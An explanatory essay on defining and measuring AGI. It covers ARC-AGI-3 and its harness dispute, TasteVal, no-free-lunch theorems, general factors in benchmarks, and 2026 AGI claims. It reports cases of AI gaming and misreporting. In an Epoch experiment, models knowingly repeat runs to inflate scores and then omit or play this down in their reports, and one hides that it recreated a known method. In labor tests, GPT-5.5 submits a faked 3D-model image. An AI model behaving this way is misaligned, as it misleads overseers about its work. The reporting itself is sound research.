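| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

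At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is again the median among players who completed the level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more actions than people, even after it learned to finish the games.

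Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### The dispute over the harness

In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

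ARC Prize originally kept special harnesses out of its official results because a clever harness may contain its designers' intelligence. Its researchers had tested one whose developers had worked with a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Evans's ANALOGY program had the same problem.

The objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for playing games. OpenAI says its settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, and TNW notes that any developer can use the same features. ARC Prize's human players could also remember what they were thinking a moment earlier. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

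The dispute also affects what the test measures. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so much of its difficulty in the standard harness came from losing track of what it had worked out. Retaining what one has learned is part of learning, but it is a different ability from discovering a game's rules.

### Has the gap between performing and learning closed?

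The case that the gap has closed is strong. Astra played games that its developers had not seen, without instructions, and on almost every level it took fewer actions than the median person who completed that level. This comes close to meeting Chollet's definition. ARC Prize had also committed itself to this measure before the test came out, in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which treats action efficiency as the same thing as learning efficiency. It would be inconsistent to reject the measure only after a machine had done well on it.

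The main objection is that the measure ignores everything before the first move. Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only experience within the game. Two models that each finish a game in 50 actions get the same score, even if one has practised on a million similar games. ARC Prize warned at launch that developers could generate such games and train on them. OpenAI's assurance about the harness doesn't cover Astra's training data.

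Defenders can answer that the human players also had prior experience the score doesn't count, since they were adults who had spent decades with objects, screens and probably video games. The designers tried to make such knowledge irrelevant for both people and machines. If they succeeded, Astra's training gave it little relevant prior knowledge, and the comparison is fair. But they also took care to make the puzzles in the first two versions unlike each other, and ARC Prize now thinks training on similar puzzles has weakened those tests.

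An action count also combines the actions a player spends learning how the game works with those spent carrying out a plan. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 12 actions. A person explores for 10 actions, then takes 18 to finish because of a few wrong turns. An AI explores for 14 actions, then finishes in 12. The AI uses fewer actions in total, 26 to the person's 28, although it needed more to learn the rules.

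Something similar may explain part of Astra's advantage, because planning inside the model doesn't count as actions. When ARC Prize gave Astra a separate workspace for running code, it wrote software for each game, including a program for solving mazes and another for predicting where the patrols would go. A person without such tools has to plan in their head. ARC Prize's average of 51.7% fewer actions doesn't separate the actions Astra saved in exploration from those it saved through planning.

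Researchers also disagree about how much scores on the games depend on perception. Models receive the screen as a grid of numbers, and the full title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) states that perception, not planning, determines results on the test. If so, some of the early low scores came from models misreading the grid rather than learning poorly. ARC Prize disagrees because Opus 4.6 could solve one of the games from the same numbers once it had a suitable harness.

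The disagreement about pretraining depends on what we count as the learner. If it is Astra as OpenAI released it, Astra learned these games at least as efficiently as people did. If it is the whole process that produced Astra, including training on a large part of human writing, ARC-AGI-3 provides very little evidence about how efficient that process is. The first matters to a company deciding whether to give the model unfamiliar work, and the second to a researcher asking whether today's training methods are an efficient route to intelligence.

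Even for the released model, the test covers only a first encounter with a short game, not learning from repeated practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports on a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, and they improved almost as much as people.

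### Learning from experiments

AI research is a harder test of whether efficient learning extends beyond games. Experiments use computing time, so a researcher who learns more from each one needs less computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this efficiency on eight unpublished problems, such as choosing data to train a language model.

The model under test proposed experiments in words and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to direct the same second model under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

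The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

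This supports the view that the gap has closed, because Opus 5.5 learned enough from its experiments to match the best expert in less than half the computing time. But like ARC-AGI-3's score, the multiplier measures only interaction with the problem, and leaves out the model's reasoning and earlier training. The experts also had prior training, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

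The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold because late progress on a problem is often slow. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the last 5%. A model that is always about 5% ahead will match the expert's final score after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. A small improvement in quality can therefore look like a large improvement in efficiency.

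Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the models relied on clear feedback. Normally a model has access to each attempt's score on a set of practice data. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with only four problems, and the experts had not tried this harder version. Still, the result suggests that some of the models' efficiency comes from having a score to improve.

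None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the model submissions adjusted or combined published methods. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, and 20% followed a known recipe. The problems evidently didn't require invention, so the results can't show whether models only recombine what they learned in training, or whether they are worse than people at inventing.

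One difference between the strongest experts and Claude Fable 5.1 did concern learning directly. The experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a chance improvement for a real one.

### Rediscovering a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that did require invention. The researchers chose a recent human discovery, a technique called SDPO in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had to develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

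On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. When the researchers adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. The transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Anyone who judged the models by these reports would have overestimated how well they performed and how much they had learned.

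By the time the researchers finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its report, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Much of Astra's lead over Sol came from its training data, so the score alone would make it look like a better inventor than it is. Critics see the same problem in ARC-AGI-3, but here the researchers could identify the prior knowledge.

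The experiment doesn't contradict Astra's success at the games, because it covered only one discovery and the two models that faced it without prior knowledge were older, including Sol, which had scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison was also demanding, since SDPO is a published success and many human teams with the same 3,000 hours would presumably have found nothing as good. No people worked under the same conditions, so we can't tell how far the models fell short of human learning.

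Even the models that had memorised the paper failed to match its results, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text, so lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle. Together with TasteVal, this suggests that the best models of late 2026 learn efficiently when they get quick, clear feedback and can build on known methods. Neither study shows that they can learn efficiently when the solution requires a new idea. Testing that requires a discovery the model has never read about, and researchers have to find a new one each time developers update their training data.

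## Can intelligence be put on a single general scale?

AI systems learn better in some situations than in others, so any overall measure of a system's intelligence has to combine its strong and weak results. Universal intelligence, Chollet's formula and the AGI score each combine them into one number. The objective-and-context account gives a profile instead, and some philosophers deny that there is a single quantity to measure.

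### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In the 1990s the mathematician David Wolpert and others proved that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well, on average, on cases they have not seen. Critics often cite these results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, against the idea of general intelligence.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version by counting. Suppose a hidden rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner has seen that the rule maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess what it maps 0 to. Most people would guess 0. But 16 inputs are unseen, and each has 19 possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the evidence. Of these, 19¹⁵ map 0 to 0, and just as many map it to each of the other 18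 numbers. If all the rules are equally likely, every guess has a 1 in 19 chance of being right.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert applies the theorems to how researchers choose between learning methods. Researchers often hold back some data and pick the method that predicts it best. On average over all possible problems, always picking the worst method would work just as well. Since nobody does that, scientists must be assuming something about the problems they will meet, but Wolpert says that nobody has stated the assumption formally.

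*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes another kind of theorem, which doesn't involve averages. Every learner fails at some task that a different learner can master, so no learner can be the best at everything.

### Why a structured world weakens the theorems

Whether the theorems about averages apply depends on which problems are included. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when all problems in a set are equally likely, all methods of searching for the best option perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the outcomes of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. For example, in a search for the highest point in a landscape, randomly shuffling the heights among locations would destroy the hills. A set of real landscapes doesn't include these shuffled versions, so a method that walks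 uphill can do better than one that picks places at random. Igel and Toussaint report that the problems people care about are unlikely to meet the condition.

Most possible data has no pattern to learn. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that at most about one random string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits, whereas real data usually compresses very well. They also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delay records, into images and gave them to neural networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks still fit the correct labels more easily than random ones. The researchers conclude that a single learner can work in many fields if it can represent complicated patterns but is biased towards simple ones.

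*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods do better than others once simpler problems get more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* goes further and calls it absurd to assume that all observations are equally likely in the real world.

Wolpert replies that he uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool and never claimed it was true. Showing that it is false doesn't tell anyone which method suits the real world, and a preference for short programs is one more assumption about that world. Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience can't justify the preference. Even if past problems all had simple solutions, predicting that the next one will too is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

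They propose preferring whatever has a short description given the information a learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do much better than an ideal learner that follows this rule only if the predictor's program already contains information about the data. The ideal learner isn't computable, and what counts as short depends on the information it starts with, much as universal intelligence depends on the reference machine.

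The theorems therefore allow for a learner that does well on practically every problem people meet but badly on patternless problems that nobody meets. Majumdar fairly uses them to argue against an AGI that could learn any task at all, but they don't rule out a system that can learn any task people can learn. They do show that a general scale must weight some problems more than others, because all learners tie if every possible problem counts the same.

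### Are people general?

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the argument that followed. LeCun said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans, and that humans are terrible at chess compared with machines. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

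In February 2026 LeCun set out the case more fully with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Like Chollet, they think evolution limited the range of tasks people can learn well. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet writing a program that plays far better is not especially hard. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

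Hassabis based his reply on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. He argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they can learn anything computable, though he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

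Much of this dispute is about what the word "general" means. Both sides accept that real brains have limits, and neither thinks people would do well in every computable environment. Hassabis judges a system's generality by what it could learn without those limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues consider only what it can learn within them.

The Turing-machine argument does little to show that people are unusually general, because an old home computer with enough added memory can also run any program. A person could carry out a chess program's steps with pencil and paper, but at one step per second, a move that needed a billion steps would take about 32 years.

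Hassabis's better evidence is that people invented chess, science and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Carlsen's weakness against computers shows that people reach a lower level at chess than machines do, but he still learned the game, and how many kinds of task someone can learn is separate from how well they can do each one. The two sides also disagree about the facts, since Goldfeder and colleagues think that human learning stays much closer to what evolution required. Both sides rely on examples, and neither has measured the range of tasks that people can learn.

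### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They consider this close to Chollet's definition, but object to calling it "general" and to using human performance as the benchmark.

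They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and doubt that the AI that folds proteins should also fold laundry. They argue partly that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They present this as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem concerns averages over problems, not energy. The argument also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others. They acknowledge that tasks with shared structure can help each other, although unrelated tasks may interfere. Whether a specialist beats a generalist therefore has to be tested for each group of tasks.

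Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable, and that each of the main rival definitions fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. But universal intelligence is a scale, and a system can be placed on it without reaching the top. They also call the Levels of AGI scheme infeasible, which requires human-level performance on a wide range of tasks. That range is finite, so limited resources don't make the goal impossible. SAI itself covers any task humans can do, although it requires only that the system be able to learn each one, which should take fewer resources than mastering them all at once.

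The charge of inconsistency applies to definitions that use "general" for human abilities, including those of Chollet, Hassabis, and Hendrycks and colleagues. Replacing "general" with "human-level" would remove the inconsistency without changing any of the tests. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that the word matters because using it leads researchers to imitate people when they could aim higher. That is a reasonable concern about research goals, but it doesn't make the definitions contradictory.

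Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger case against OpenAI's definition. It refers to "most economically valuable work", which testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks to check. But SAI has a similar problem. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, so testers can't tell which tasks outside the human range count. They also don't say whether to measure speed in hours, examples or computing power. If one system learns protein folding faster and another learns laundry faster, testers would also have to weight the tasks to say which system adapts faster overall.

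### Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

The choice of weights would matter much less if systems better at one thing were usually better at everything. This is partly true of people. Scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Factor analysis summarises this pattern as a general factor, *g*, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

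In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

Later studies mostly found an even larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. For those 19, the share was 90%.

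A larger analysis uses a leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, started with 421 model configurations, meaning models at particular settings, and found 96 with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.79. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the combination of scores that captures the most variation accounts for

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

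If the 12 tests were unrelated, the share would be 1/12, or 8%. If they correlated with each other at 0.47, which is typical of people, it would be (1 + 11 × 0.47)/12 ≈ 51%. With Zhu's correlation of 0.79, it would be about 81%, close to the 79% that Zhu found.

These studies mostly use benchmarks designed for AI. *CogBattery* (2026) instead tested 54 models on cognitive tasks that psychologists use with people, and the leading component accounted for only 39% of the variance in their scores.

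| Study | Systems analysed | Tests | Largest share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical studies of people | People | Mental tests | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 models | Human cognitive tasks | 39% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |

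The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods and tests. The choice of tests may explain much of the gap between models and people. Ilić and Gignac used no tests of spatial ability, so their tests were more alike, and similar tests produce similar results. Their tests were also longer and more reliable than most tests given to people, so random error weakened the correlations less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

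*CogBattery* also found that test scores that correlate in people may not correlate in models. Scores on working-memory tasks had a correlation of 0.32 in people but 0.08 in models, while the correlation for another pair of tasks was 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models. A task that is a good sign of a wider ability in people may therefore be a poor sign of it in a model.

Release dates also account for some of the common factor. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together over time. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment using a somewhat different measure, and the share fell from 74.5% to just under 60%. As Zhu notes, this adjustment removes some real progress. A strong common factor remains even among models of the same age.

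Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Zhu's figure of 79% for a much larger group in July 2026 gives no sign of a further decline, although the benchmarks are different.

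### What a common factor would show

A strong common factor makes a single index useful for prediction, because a language model that does well on one benchmark probably does well on the others. But the index loses some information. When Zhu tried to predict each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the other eleven, using three factors worked slightly better than using one, at least with the statistical methods that predicted best.

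*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of capability, but it also acknowledges a second pattern, found in an analysis it cites. This pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness", combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics and is common among Anthropic's Claude models.

Models' scores can share a common factor even if no single ability lies behind them all. Newer phones usually have better cameras, screens and batteries, so a factor analysis of phones would produce a strong general factor, but no part of a phone is its "general quality". Similarly, a developer that uses more data and computing power may improve many separate abilities at once. Psychologists have the same dispute about *g*. Some think it reflects a real capacity, such as mental speed, while others think tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests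 also use.

The general factor also doesn't show how close a model is to human intelligence, because it describes only differences between models. If every model in a study lacked long-term memory, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, factor analysis couldn't reveal that shared weakness. Ilić and Gignac point out that psychologists find a general factor among people at every level of ability, so finding one among models doesn't mean the models have reached a particular level. They called the factor they found "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

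The factor also depends on which systems are in the sample. Adding chess programs and protein-folding systems would weaken the correlations, since each is excellent at one task and useless at most others. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes a warning from Epoch AI that specialised models may score low on its capabilities index "despite being very capable within their domain".

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are so many kinds of goals and environments, they think any way of listing and weighing them all would be arbitrary. Any plausible formula for overall intelligence has an alternative that is about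 as plausible but gives a very different result.

Suppose two systems have these scores out of 100:

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 |
| Understanding everyday scenes | 40 | 75 |
| Managing long projects | 45 | 70 |

One tester gives mathematics 60% of the weight and the other two abilities 20% each:

P: 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 45 = 74

Q: 0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 = 65

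Another gives mathematics 20% and the others 40% each:

P: 0.2 × 95 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.4 × 45 = 53

Q: 0.2 × 60 + 0.4 × 75 + 0.4 × 70 = 70

The order reverses even though neither system has changed. If the other two abilities share the remaining weight equally, P scores higher only when mathematics gets more than about 46% of the total weight.

Some rankings don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 on the AGI score, for example, and would do so under any positive weights because it did at least as well in all ten domains. When abilities rise together, as they mostly do among language models, many rankings will hold regardless of the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is much stronger for comparisons between models and people, whose strengths differ more. Whether GPT-5 ranks above a person, for instance, depends on how heavily knowledge and long-term memory are weighted.

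Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence may far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that almost anyone could do. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways people can't see. A 2019 study that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that are invisible to people. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that these programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

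Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre mistake doesn't disprove a system's general intelligence, and that a high IQ score doesn't establish it. But their definition of general intelligence depends on the range of goals a system can achieve, so a system that failed at many kinds of task would have less of it. Testers therefore need to find out how far a failure extends, for instance by varying the task and trying related ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls AI an "alien intelligence", suggests adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

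Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns against expecting AI to pass through a humanlike stage before it becomes superintelligent. A system could overtake people at one task after another and still be worse than them at something simple, such as counting. People waiting for a machine that matched them at everything could then fail to notice how capable the system had become.

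## What each definition says about today's systems

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. He left readers to decide whether Astra met their own definition but added, "I think we're there", according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X. Neither named a test that Astra had passed, so whether they were right depends on the definition of AGI.

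### The claims of September 2026

Constantin says OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company's charter more specifically describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A very smart model that needed constant supervision could meet the first definition but not the second. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing". He thought that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next model would cross most people's threshold.

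Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang didn't mention this definition in his September post. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). These ties don't make Huang wrong, but he gave readers no way to check his claim.

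The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, tried to supply the missing tests a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. Astra has scores on many benchmarks, including 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on using a computer, 57.2% on an exam of expert questions, and two scores on ARC-AGI-3. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't account for. Astra has no direct results for other proposed abilities, and some older proposals, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, would need a robot.

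The society concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that Astra's results are evidence about several proposed components of AGI. It also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the solution, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

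One test on the society's list has a definite pass mark. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The three that Roytburg mentions are writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. People can dispute the choice of tasks, but if OpenAI claimed to have succeeded at eight, others could check the claim.

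### Applying the main accounts

On the behavioural account, the case for AGI is fairly strong. The four professors who wrote in *Nature* had already credited weaker models with general intelligence in February. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came even earlier, with the first large language models, because users could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He considers those models general but barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

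Tests with a fixed list of human abilities can't confirm this for Astra, because the latest model with a ten-domain AGI score is GPT-5, at 57%. The best recent evidence comes from ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65% on the grading criteria. A report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be of little use if a colleague has to redo the analysis. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of both, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

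No frontier model appears to have a published score for universal intelligence. The closest test is ARC-AGI-3, in which each game is a small environment with a goal. But people designed the games for human players, so the games are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula.

Under the objective-and-context account, test results form a profile instead of a single verdict. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares five models on more than a dozen benchmarks. Fable 5.2 beats Astra on every benchmark where both have a score, so it ranks higher under any weighting of those benchmarks. Anyone who thought in September that benchmark results like these made Astra an AGI should also consider Fable 5.2 an AGI.

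Other comparisons depend on the test or even on the scoring rule. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. On one benchmark of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a list of criteria, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1,800 to 1,785 in Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. None of these figures measures how well a model adapts when its objective changes partway through, which is the other half of the definition.

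Almost no measurements exist for the navigational account. Zhan and colleagues played their Survival Game with models from early 2025 or before, and there seems to be no published search score *K* for a frontier model. The ARC-AGI-3 games allow a rough estimate, because random play solves their levels at most once in 10,000 attempts. If Astra solves a level in one attempt, its *K*, measured in attempts, is at least log₁₀(10,000/1) = 4. People who solve the level on their first attempt get the same score, so it shows only that both do far better than chance. It also doesn't show whether Astra would find another route if someone blocked the usual one.

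The most impressive result under any of the definitions is Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the test based on Chollet's definition. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers only a specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. Musser reports a different objection from Joscha Bach, who helped to found AGI research. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than a person after reading far less. By that standard, Astra's huge training set counts against it.

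### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter definition requires a measure of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides one based on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. They cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

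An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators judge whether the result satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards.

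In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for Astra.

Better harnesses explain some of this rise. In the harness for the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client, inspected the work and sent it back for changes, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 新智元. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while the other models had a limit of $50. The same tests showed that the index still needs human judges, because automated graders gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model.

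The charter specifies "most" economically valuable work, and Fable 5.2's 41.3% is less than half. With about 240 projects, the sampling error is roughly six percentage points either way, so Fable 5.2 probably falls short. The half-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is too small to show which is better.

The automation rate also counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally, although the definition concerns economic value. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would have an automation rate of 50%. But each of those 120 projects cost $200 or less, so the agent would have done at most $24,000 of about $144,000 worth of work, or a sixth. Mazeika and colleagues therefore propose also reporting the dollars earned.

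The index leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work that clients can judge only after a delay, so 41.3% of the index doesn't correspond to 41.3% of the economy. But the index is also harder than the charter requires, because each project has its own specialist. Few architects can also produce a soundtrack, so any one person would probably score very low. Even a second architect given the same brief would sometimes produce something worse than the first, so the human level is below 100%.

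A high score would also not show that a system has the autonomy the charter requires. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but that he had to supervise it for three hours.

Other economic definitions rely on the choices of employers or investors. *Pathways to AGI* describes an "Economic Turing Test" by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which an AI passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing it is an AI. Mann would count a system as "transformative AI" if it passed for half of all jobs, weighted by money. An agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits, which reflects a company's sales more than its models' abilities.

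Halperin would look at real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth that investors expect. If investors believed forecasts of 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%. Rates are far below that, and Astra's release hardly changed them. This is reasonable evidence that investors don't expect an economic transformation soon. It is weaker evidence about what Astra can do, because investors can be wrong and businesses may be slow to adopt a capable system.

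### The readings side by side

The table gives one or two instruments for each definition, though most have several.

| Definition | Unit of achievement | Instrument | Latest reading | What would count as progress | What the instrument misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Human-level results on many kinds of task | Ten-domain AGI score | 57% for GPT-5, in 2025 | Gains in the weakest domains, such as long-term memory | Physical skills, and how the system gained its abilities |
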